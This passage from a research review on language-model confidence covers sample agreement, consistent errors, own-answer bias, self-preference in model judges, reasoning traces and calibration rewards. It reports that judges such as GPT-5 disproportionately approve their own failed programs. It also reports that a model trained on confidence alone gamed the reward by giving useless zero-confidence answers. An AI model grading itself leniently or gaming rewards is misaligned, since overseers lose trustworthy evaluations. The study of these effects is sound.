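| PopQA, average of three models | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.705 |
| TriviaQA, average of three models | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.695 |
| Overall | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 |

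First-token confidence outperformed agreement by meaning in all six combinations of model and question set, but the difference was statistically significant in only three, so it is fairer to say that first-token confidence was as good as agreement than that it was better. Adding agreement to first-token confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average. Sok and colleagues' first-token result for Llama 3.1 8B is consistent with these findings.

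When a model starts a short answer straight away, its first-token probabilities depend only on the prompt, so most of what ten samples reveal is already available when the model finishes reading. Agreement is useful for this reason, but it isn't evidence that attempting an answer adds much. When a model starts with a long introduction or works through a problem, no single token provides the same information, and Gabriel and Wang tested only short factual answers.

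*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in very small models answering multiple-choice questions. In its example, a model with half a billion parameters answered "D" with a token entropy of zero when the right answer was B, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A model that is certain to write "D" should write it in nearly every sample, so the samples probably came from a different setting, such as a higher temperature. The example shows that a small model can give a wrong answer a token probability near 1, but it's weak evidence that agreement adds information beyond the token probabilities.

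### Errors that repeat

Agreement can't reveal a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to detect only errors that change from sample to sample. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that, in some question sets, the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions where all five sampled answers agreed.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more, so consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

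They then tested how well each method separates right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the average AUROC over four models and two question sets, calculated from the individual results.

| Method | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
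| The same probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail in the last column because Tan and colleagues had already sorted the errors by consistency, which is what it measures. It falls below chance because right answers sometimes vary, which makes them look less certain than wrong answers that never vary. Every method does worse on consistent errors, but P(True) loses much less than semantic entropy, so asking the model about a finished answer catches some errors that repeating the question doesn't.

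If the right answers are similar in both columns, the AUROC on a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the two figures. By this rough estimate, P(True) does better than semantic entropy once consistent errors make up about a third of all errors. That would fit Farquhar and colleagues' impression that P(True) becomes more competitive in larger models.

A second model helps because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a consistent error. The method in the last row of the table uses a second model's activations as that model reads the first model's answer.

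#### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A consistent error doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different introductory text. The models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, got 3–14% of these questions wrong. Llama 3.1 8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed to the arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate.

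Simhi and colleagues then measured the models' certainty in these wrong answers with semantic entropy and two measures based on the first token. Depending on the model, question set and measure, 9–43% of the errors had high certainty. These percentages apply only to errors on questions the model could answer. If a model gets 10% of such questions wrong and has high certainty in a quarter of those errors, it gives confident wrong answers to 2.5% of the questions it knows.

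Repeating the same prompt wouldn't reveal these errors, but rewording it might, since a different introduction had produced the right answer. Rewording doesn't always work, because high-certainty errors also recurred across prompts more often than other errors did.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used rewording to sort the wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B gave to factual questions. They asked each question in about ten ways and with several sets of instructions.

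| Share of wrong answers | Instructions only to answer | Instructions that also allow "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Some version of the question gets a right answer | 62% | 64% |
| Every version gets a wrong answer | 36% | 4% |
| No right answer, but the model sometimes expresses uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

When the model was allowed to admit uncertainty, it did so in place of most of the errors that no rewording could fix. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the few that remained, compared with about a third of the errors that rewording could fix. Detectors that used the model's internal states did best on errors that no rewording could fix.

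The 62% figure overstates how easy those errors are to correct. With 30 rewordings of each question, the typical question in that group got a right answer only 13–17% of the time, so a vote among the answers would usually still pick a wrong one.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean an error that no rewording fixes, while Farquhar and colleagues use it to mean an error that changes arbitrarily between samples. Figures for "confabulation" from the two papers therefore measure different things.

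### Retrieval or concentration

Agreement measures how concentrated a model's answers are. Successful recall concentrates them, but so do other things.

A model's repeated answers can agree because it has a strong guess. PopQA contains standard questions such as "What is X's occupation?" When Chauhan asked GPT-4o and Gemini about obscure people, they sometimes repeated a common answer such as "politician" with high probability. About 30% of their answers about obscure people had both high agreement and high token probability. In such cases the model hasn't recalled anything about the person, and its answers agree because of the form of the question.

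Repeated answers also agree when the model recalls the wrong thing. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on the model's stored information about the subject from false answers that barely use it. Agreement over five samples separated true answers from false answers that barely use this information with an AUROC of 0.84, but from those that draw on it with an AUROC of only 0.62. The model reaches a false answer that draws on stored information by much the same process as a true one, so it repeats both about equally often.

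Agreement across repeated answers is also a weak sign of correctness on questions about common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an average semantic entropy of 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77–0.92 for probes. Agreement was similarly unreliable when Koriat's participants matched foreign words, because the answers that most people chose were often wrong.

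Temperature also affects agreement. Suppose a model answers with a single token and gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is 21%. At 0.5, the setting Tan and colleagues used, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and the chance that all 15 samples give it rises to 83%. The model's knowledge is the same in both cases, but at the lower temperature the error usually counts as consistent.

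Low agreement is equally ambiguous evidence of what the model has stored. In Kim and colleagues' data, a model could sometimes give the right answer to a question it usually got wrong, so the fact may have been available even though most samples missed it. Agreement is better evidence of what the model will answer next time than of whether it knows the fact.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a model on several differently worded answers to each question, so that its sampled answers will differ more when it is uncertain. This could expose weak guesses, but it is less likely to help with a falsehood that the model learned thoroughly, because reworded versions of the falsehood are still grouped as the same answer.

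Agreement is also a poor check on the trained question-only judgments, because Yax and colleagues and Fu and colleagues found that those judgments mostly track consistency too. Both measures would show high confidence in the same repeated mistake.

### Questions with several right answers, or none

A model asked ten times to name a band from Manchester might name ten different bands, all correctly. Its success rate is 1, but the largest group of matching answers holds only a tenth of the samples, and the entropy is at its maximum. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues more generally that variety in answers counts as failure only when a question has one right answer or a small set of them.

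The same problem arises when a model must explain a decision. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) measured semantic entropy over a model's reasons for the grades it gave students' work. In one language-arts example, the human graders agreed completely but the entropy was high (1.33), apparently because the marking scheme allowed several valid justifications. Across the study, entropy predicted disagreement between human graders with an AUROC of only 0.60.

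Disagreement can also come from an ambiguous question. Someone who asks when a band formed may get two dates because two bands share the name. *CLAIM* (2026) therefore uses disagreement between the answers of several models to decide when to ask the user for clarification. For that purpose, the entropy of the answers is useful even if every answer is right under some reading of the question.

Questions with no answer cause the opposite problem. Chauhan found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B made up a confident answer 88–93% of the time on a set of unanswerable questions. Agreement, token probabilities and judges did little better than chance at distinguishing these answers from responses that properly declined. For GPT-4o, P(True) scored 0.33, far worse than chance.

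Chauhan attributes this to the models repeating the same made-up answer each time, but the evidence comes mainly from Llama. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the measure of agreement required identical wording and was zero for every question, so it can't show whether the made-up answers matched in meaning. Of Llama's responses, 62% had both high agreement and high token probability. Another 27% also had high token probability but varied from sample to sample.

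## Bias toward one's own answers

The model that judges a finished answer is usually the model that wrote it. If it named The Stone Roses because it wrongly believes they opened the Boardwalk, it will probably still believe that when someone asks it to check. Three different effects can make a model too confident in its own answers, and each needs a different experiment to isolate it:

- The model may trust an answer more because the prompt presents it as the model's own. To test this, researchers show the same answer under different labels.
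- The model may favour wording it finds probable, whoever wrote it. To test this, they leave out the label and compare two wordings of the same correct answer.
- The false belief or missing fact that caused an error may also hide it. To test this, they have other models judge the same answer, or have the same model judge other models' errors.

### The same answer under two labels

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects, and a smaller and a larger model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They presented each of a question's four options separately, once in the model's own turn of the conversation, as if it had just given that answer, and once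 in the user's message along with the question. The model then gave its confidence as P(True), as a percentage, or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

Each option appeared under both labels, so a difference between the labels cannot be due to an option's wording or the model's beliefs about it. The table gives averages over the six models.

| | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
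|---|---|---|---|
| Extra confidence in "own" answers (points) | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| ECE, shown as the model's own | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| ECE, shown as the user's | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |
| Brier score, shown as the model's own | 0.297 | 0.547 | 0.433 |
| Brier score, shown as the user's | 0.208 | 0.352 | 0.181 |

All six models were more confident in "own" answers with every method, but the size of the effect varied. With percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B. The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2 (8 to 22 points) and on school maths, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options (averages of 8 to 20 points).

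Exactly one of the four options is right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was 198% to 315% when the options were presented as the model's own answers and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's. A total of 315% is an average of 79% per option, although only one in four is right. The model judged each option in a separate prompt, so it couldn't see its judgments of the others.

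Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence. This needs no retraining and lowered the ECE with all three methods. But almost anything that lowers confidence would help in this test, because three-quarters of the answers are wrong. With percentages, average confidence fell by 0.181 and the ECE by 0.179, so lower confidence alone could account for nearly all of the improvement. A judge that gave 25% confidence every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Even with the answer presented as the user's, only the phrases had a better Brier score than that, and the difference was slight.

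With percentages and phrases, the two prompts differed in wording as well as in who gave the answer. The user asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the effect.

The label also contributes less to overconfidence than the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the researchers measured confidence from the probabilities of the four options, that training raised the ECE by 13 points on average, while putting the question in a chat format added less than 3.

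A similar bias can affect judgments made before answering. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted higher scores on a capability test and less harmful behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about a generic AI agent. Asking about the generic agent gave predictions that were at least as accurate, which fits Moran and Whiting's finding that confidence before answering mostly reflects difficulty shared between models.

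### Why calibration suffers more than ranking

Suppose the label raises confidence in every answer by the same amount. If a right answer goes from 0.7 to 0.9 and a wrong one from 0.4 to 0.6, their order doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same, but the scores no longer match accuracy. If confidence was already too high by b on average, raising it by d increases the Brier score by d² + 2bd. A rise of 0.18 therefore adds about 0.03 to the Brier score of a calibrated judge and about 0.14 to that of a judge whose confidence was already 0.3 too high.

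In practice, the ranking can get worse too. Confidence can't go above 1, so adding 0.18 to scores of 0.85 and 0.95 raises both to 1 and leaves them tied. The ranking also changes if the system compares the model's answers with someone else's. If a wrong answer of its own rises from 0.5 to 0.68, it ranks above another model's right answer at 0.6.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results can't show whether the label harms discrimination. Their plots suggest that confidence rose most for a group of wrong answers, which got near-zero confidence when labeled as the user's and up to 60% when labeled as the model's own. A larger rise for wrong answers would make them harder to tell from right ones.

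### Sticking with a first choice

The label also affects what a model does next. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt gave the model advice from another model and let it change its answer. This prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The replacement erases the first choice completely, which researchers can't do with people.

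The researchers invented the adviser, including its answer and stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first choice and 13.1% when it could. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a first choice it could see.

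The researchers also compared Gemma's final confidence in its first choice with the confidence it should have had according to probability theory, given its starting confidence and the adviser's accuracy. They measured confidence using the probabilities Gemma gave the two options. The table shows the average difference, with positive numbers meaning overconfidence.

| The adviser | First choice hidden | First choice shown |
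|---|---|---|
| gives no answer | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.2, though it provided no new information. Disagreement lowered its confidence too far. Suppose a model is 80% confident in B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks A. The probability of B should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 0.63. When its first choice was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as it should have, which in this example would take it to about 0.37 and make the model switch to A. Gemma gave agreement roughly the right weight. In the bottom right cell, the boost from seeing its own answer and the overreaction to disagreement mostly cancel, so confidence can look nearly right even though the model handles both pieces of evidence badly.

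Simple copying doesn't explain why Gemma kept its answers. On an easy task (picking the even number out of two), the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the prompt showed its real answer. The bias also persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so it doesn't depend on recalling facts from training.

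In the most useful control, the researchers changed only the label, telling Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it could see the answer and 31.3% when it couldn't, so the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the label caused the effect, since the answer itself was the same. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview, all now old models, also stuck with answers they could see.

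Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued that people who have chosen an answer look mostly for reasons to support it, but Gemma answered in a fixed format with no room to write down reasons. Kumaran and colleagues suggest instead that the model treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it. However, the question is still in the prompt, so the model has less need for this shortcut.

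In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models often corrected an error when it appeared to come from someone else but left it alone in their own output. This blind spot averaged 64.5% and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, according to the summary in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). The models therefore knew enough to fix many of these errors but needed a prompt to do so.

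Attributing a model's answer to another person or source could make the model defer to it. Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, notes that models tend to agree with what users assert. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found lower confidence in the user's answers, so in their test the own-answer bias was stronger than any deference. A more authoritative label could reverse this result. In Kumar's tests, a note from a "verified source" endorsing a wrong answer changed 45–88% of the right answers in seven of eight models. Presenting a model's answer as a search result could make the judge even less critical of it.

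### Familiar wording and shared mistakes

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for the probability that a supplied answer was right, without saying who wrote it.

Many trivia questions have several accepted answers, such as a full name and a nickname. The models gave the standard form 11 points more confidence than the first listed alternative. The standard form matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases and the alternative in 18%. Both forms state the same fact, so the difference in confidence isolates the preference for familiar wording.

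The models also gave their own wrong answers 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of familiar wording from that of belief in the answer. Their own wrong answers got about as much confidence as the correct answers, so a model that had made a mistake usually couldn't identify the correct answer when shown it.

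The models were not much better at telling a right answer from another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave the right answer more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46%, and less in 22%. Counting ties as half, that is an AUROC of about 0.55, close to chance. Their confidence in the right answer to a different question averaged 18%, so they could reject an irrelevant answer but not a plausible wrong one.

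A model's own mistakes look plausible to it, which fits Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 finding that models judged smaller models' answers more accurately than their own. Relabeling who wrote an answer can't remove this kind of error in judgment.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this bias on computer programs, where running the program settles whether it passes a test. Twelve models wrote programs and then judged, test by test, whether each program would pass. The researchers measured how often each judge predicted a pass when the program had failed. They divided the judge's rate for its own programs by its average rate for programs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

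Most of the models had ratios above 1. The ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5, although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. GPT-5 rarely approved a failed program, but when it did, the program was much more likely to be its own. Strong models make subtler mistakes, so the researchers also compared programs that were about equally hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, but zero in the easiest.

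The judges weren't told who wrote each program, so an authorship label can't explain the bias. Misreading the task probably explains much of it, since a model that misunderstood the problem while writing the program would misunderstand it again while checking. The bias was much weaker on simple instructions such as "use no commas", which a judge can check without solving anything. Most ratios for these instructions were between 1.0 and 1.3, and only two were clearly above 1. Pombal and colleagues also found that the bias was only weakly related to how probable the judge found the text.

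### Models grading their own work

Developers often use language models to grade other models' work, which has produced more evidence of bias. A high grade for a model's own work doesn't prove bias, because the work may be good. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) use human scores to account for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and both trained human raters and the same nine models scored every answer. A regression predicts each judge's score from the human score, plus a bonus that applies only to the judge's own answers. In their illustration, a judge gives another model's answer 0.4 and its own equally good answer 0.65, so the bonus is 0.25.

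The bonuses in the real data were much smaller, around 0.02, but that was about the size of the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models favoured themselves and other models from the same company. Llama 3 8B marked itself down, especially on faithfulness to the source text.

Other studies also report models that underrate themselves. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B scored its own summaries lower than other models did, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own higher. In Pombal and colleagues' test on medical conversations, the two Llama 4 models were 20–29% less likely to overrate their own replies than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of more than 4 points out of 100.

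A model can seem to underrate its own work when the other models judging that work are too generous. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored its own work 0.33 lower than other models did, but within 0.1 of the scores from 26 human experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored its own work 0.31 lower than other models did, but 0.20 higher than the experts did.

Measured bias also depends on whether judges score or rank the answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did on average, by a mean of 1.22 places and by almost three for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points (out of 5) lower than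 the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. Terra seems to mark all answers strictly, which lowers its scores but doesn't affect its ranking. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the results show that the judges disagree but not which of them is right.

When Ansari and colleagues revealed who wrote each answer, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' result, where the bias depended on the label. But Ansari and colleagues put a name next to each answer in a list, while Kumaran and colleagues presented the answer as the model's previous turn in the conversation. A model's own previous turn may affect its judgment much more than its name does.

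Using several judges can reduce this bias. In Pombal and colleagues' test on simple instructions, a majority vote of judges from five model families was less biased than the individual judges and at least as accurate, but some bias remained. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), larger models favoured their own answers less than smaller ones did, although GPT-5's result on programs shows that a large model can still favour its own. A vote can't remove an error that all the judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of another model's behaviour agreed with that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not.

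Most of these studies measure which answers a judge favours and don't report an AUROC for its confidence. Pombal and colleagues come closest, because they count wrong answers that the judge approved.

### How the measuring prompt changes the result

Kim and Kang's main experiment measured discrimination, and it gives a reason to be careful when comparing confidence scores from different prompts. They asked each model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. Keeping both fixed, they then calculated a second score from the probability of the answer's tokens, once after the bare question and once after the full prompt that had produced the answer. The table gives averages over five models and four question sets.

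| | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence appeared to rank answers better with the bare question but worse with the original prompt. Which method was better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt. Telling the model to reply with only a short guess was enough to remove the advantage of stated confidence.

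The nearly identical ECE figures for the two token scores are misleading. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question, where the score was usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, where it was always too high. A threshold for declining to answer that works with one prompt would therefore fail with the other.

Token probabilities also favoured the answer the model had produced in the same context. After the original prompt, that answer scored 0.187 higher than the same model's answer from a different prompt. After the bare question, the difference was only 0.008. A system that compares an answer it has just produced with one from another context would therefore tend to prefer the new one even if it is no better.

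Kim and Kang used short factual questions and small models, though the shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters. On average, the change of context moved the AUROC gap between the two methods by 0.189, far more than Kale's typical gain of about 0.04 from judging after the answer. The figures aren't directly comparable because Kale compared stated percentages. But a study would need to use the same instructions before and after the answer to show that such a small gain comes from seeing it.

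## Confidence before, during and after written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the *reasoning trace*, can run to thousands of tokens, so a judgment made after the attempt can draw on far more than a short answer such as "Oasis". The trace can include facts the model half remembered, bands it ruled out and any step where its reasoning failed.

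In an example from Finlay and colleagues, one person catches flu, 196 people have it after two rounds of infection, and the model must find how many people each patient infects per round. Before reasoning, the model put its chance of success at 0.8. Its equation had no whole-number solution, so it tried 13 and 14, found that neither fitted, and answered 14 anyway with a confidence of 0.3. The correct answer is 13, because the model's equation left out the people the first patient infects in the second round. The failed working revealed a problem that the question and the number 14 alone would not have. Confidence can also rise during reasoning. When asked whose secretary Della Street was, the model started at 0.2, recalled the television series *Perry Mason* while reasoning, and finished at 0.9.

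However, the trace is the model's own argument for its answer. Models are already overconfident in their answers, and a page of fluent argument could make that worse.

### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open models that reason at length with ordinary models built on the same four bases, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of two factual sets (TriviaQA and NonambigQA, which has unambiguous search queries) and four sets of hard multiple-choice questions, half of them on maths. Each model worked on the question, considered how sure it was, and chose one of ten confidence levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

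The reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count is slightly too high, because the published scores for QwQ and for Qwen3 in its thinking mode are identical on all six sets, presumably through a copying error. Without the duplicate, the reasoning model still did better in 27 of 30.

The factual sets are the fairer test because reasoning barely changes accuracy on them. The table shows three of the pairs, with the ordinary model's score first.

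| Base model | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (R1-Distill) | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| GLM-4 (GLM-Z1) | 0.08 → 0.03 | 0.68 → 0.78 | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| EXAONE 3.5 (EXAONE Deep) | 0.13 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

The gain in discrimination is small for Qwen and EXAONE. Most of Qwen's improvement is in calibration. The ordinary model gave 85% or 95% confidence to more than four in five of its TriviaQA answers, while the reasoning model used more of the confidence scale. GLM improved on both measures, even though its reasoning version's accuracy on NonambigQA was 7 percentage points lower.

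In all three exceptions, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC on multiple-choice questions. The options gave ordinary models a hint about whether they were right. Yoon and colleagues found that these models tended to report 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the nearest one.

### Which parts of the trace help

Yoon and colleagues also cut each trace off at eleven points, from beginning to end, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. In most cases, the reasoning models' judgments improved steadily as more of the trace was kept. The ordinary models also wrote out some working, but their Brier score on NonambigQA was best when all of it was cut.

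In one trace, the model's answer was Cleisthenes, the Athenian reformer, at every point, but its confidence changed. Confidence rose when the model recalled that he had created the Council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled Pericles out.

To find out which parts of a trace matter, they had GPT-4.1 edit the traces of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen, then asked that model again for its answer and confidence. They checked 100 edits of each kind by hand and judged more than 90% of them sound.

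| R1-Distill-Qwen's trace | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Without the passage on how sure it is | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Without detours and rejected alternatives | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| No trace | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

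Removing the detours from the reasoning hurt calibration the most, leaving the model about as badly calibrated as it was with no reasoning. Removing the passage in which it discussed its own confidence had little effect. With the hedges removed, the model was overconfident. On TriviaQA it used almost only two confidence levels, 65% and 95%, but its AUROC rose because the 95% answers were mostly right and the 65% answers were mostly wrong.

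Removing the detours from the reasoning also removed evidence that the model had struggled. The model then judged a tidier argument than the one that had produced the answer, so its overconfidence is not surprising. Detours may work somewhat like repeated sampling. A model that names Pericles and has trouble ruling him out has revealed a competing candidate, as a second sampled answer might.

Exploring alternatives also helped ordinary models, without special training, when the prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80 for GLM-4 and from 0.71 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5. But making a reasoning model continue past its natural stopping point, by adding "Wait" to the end of its trace, brought no reliable gain.

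### Longer reasoning and confident mistakes

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models from the winter of 2024–25, including o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Raising the amount of reasoning from low to high made them more overconfident, especially on the questions they got wrong.

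The survey by Liu and colleagues describes work by Sha and colleagues in which long traces raised accuracy but worsened discrimination, the models' ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Small models trained on a large model's traces also lost some of this ability.

The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less in models that already reasoned. Both results could hold if some reasoning helps but adding more doesn't, as the "Wait" experiment also suggests.

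Average confidence in wrong answers is also a misleading measure, because reasoning changes which answers are wrong. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes, five with a confidence of 0.6 and five with 0.9, for an average of 0.75. If longer reasoning corrects the first five, the average rises to 0.9, although the model's confidence in the remaining mistakes hasn't changed.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 46% with no reasoning to 74% with heavy reasoning. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 49 points without reasoning and by about 25 points with heavy reasoning, which implies that average confidence rose from about 95% to about 98%. In these runs, reasoning therefore raised confidence slightly and also improved calibration, because accuracy rose much more. With an average confidence of 98%, the model could rarely have expressed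 much doubt about an answer. On one logic question, it gave the same wrong answer with a confidence of 1.0 both without reasoning and with a little of it.

Another frequently cited negative result measures something else. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave models statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked how much confidence the scientists had assigned to each, from "low" to "very high". Gemini 2.5 Flash overestimated the scientists' confidence more as its reasoning budget grew. That is an error about climate science, and it doesn't show whether the model can judge its own answers. (Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49% of the labels right from memory and 89% with web search, but the reports print the label after each statement, so the search may simply have found it.)

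Having a model review its reasoning trace in a separate step has mixed effects on calibration. Mei and colleagues gave models back their traces and asked for a new confidence score, in some versions telling them to look for flaws. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Training a model to reason doesn't seem to help it judge beforehand whether it will succeed at a task. Liu and colleagues report that Barkan and colleagues found reasoning models no better at this than other models.

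### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess carries no penalty if it is wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5 7B with this reward on questions about supplied paragraphs, some of which lacked the facts needed to answer. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. The model's ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores as a model that always states 100% confidence and is wrong 37% of the time.

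Their alternative subtracts the squared error of the confidence from the reward. If q is the confidence the model states after reasoning, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q². The expected reward is highest when q equals p, the true chance of being right. It is then p², so the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Fleming and colleagues paid people by the same rule in the dot-counting experiment.

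The reward must include a term for being right. With only the penalty, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right would score −p(1 − p) on average, which is zero whether the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong. A model could then earn the maximum by giving useless answers with zero confidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, saw this happen when they trained a model on accuracy first and then on confidence alone. When asked for (sin α + cos α)/(sin α − 3 cos α) given tan α = 2, the model stated a confidence of 0.005 and replied that the instruction was unclear. The correct answer is −3.

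With the combined reward, Damani and colleagues cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy fell by only a point. On six sets of questions unlike the training data, the ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The reward improved calibration more than writing about uncertainty did. The trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip this written analysis, while adding the analysis to the model trained with the standard reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

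The model trained this way gives no estimate until it has finished reasoning. On maths, its confidence was also a worse guide to whether its answers were correct than a separate classifier that read the finished solutions (AUROC 0.67 versus 0.78).

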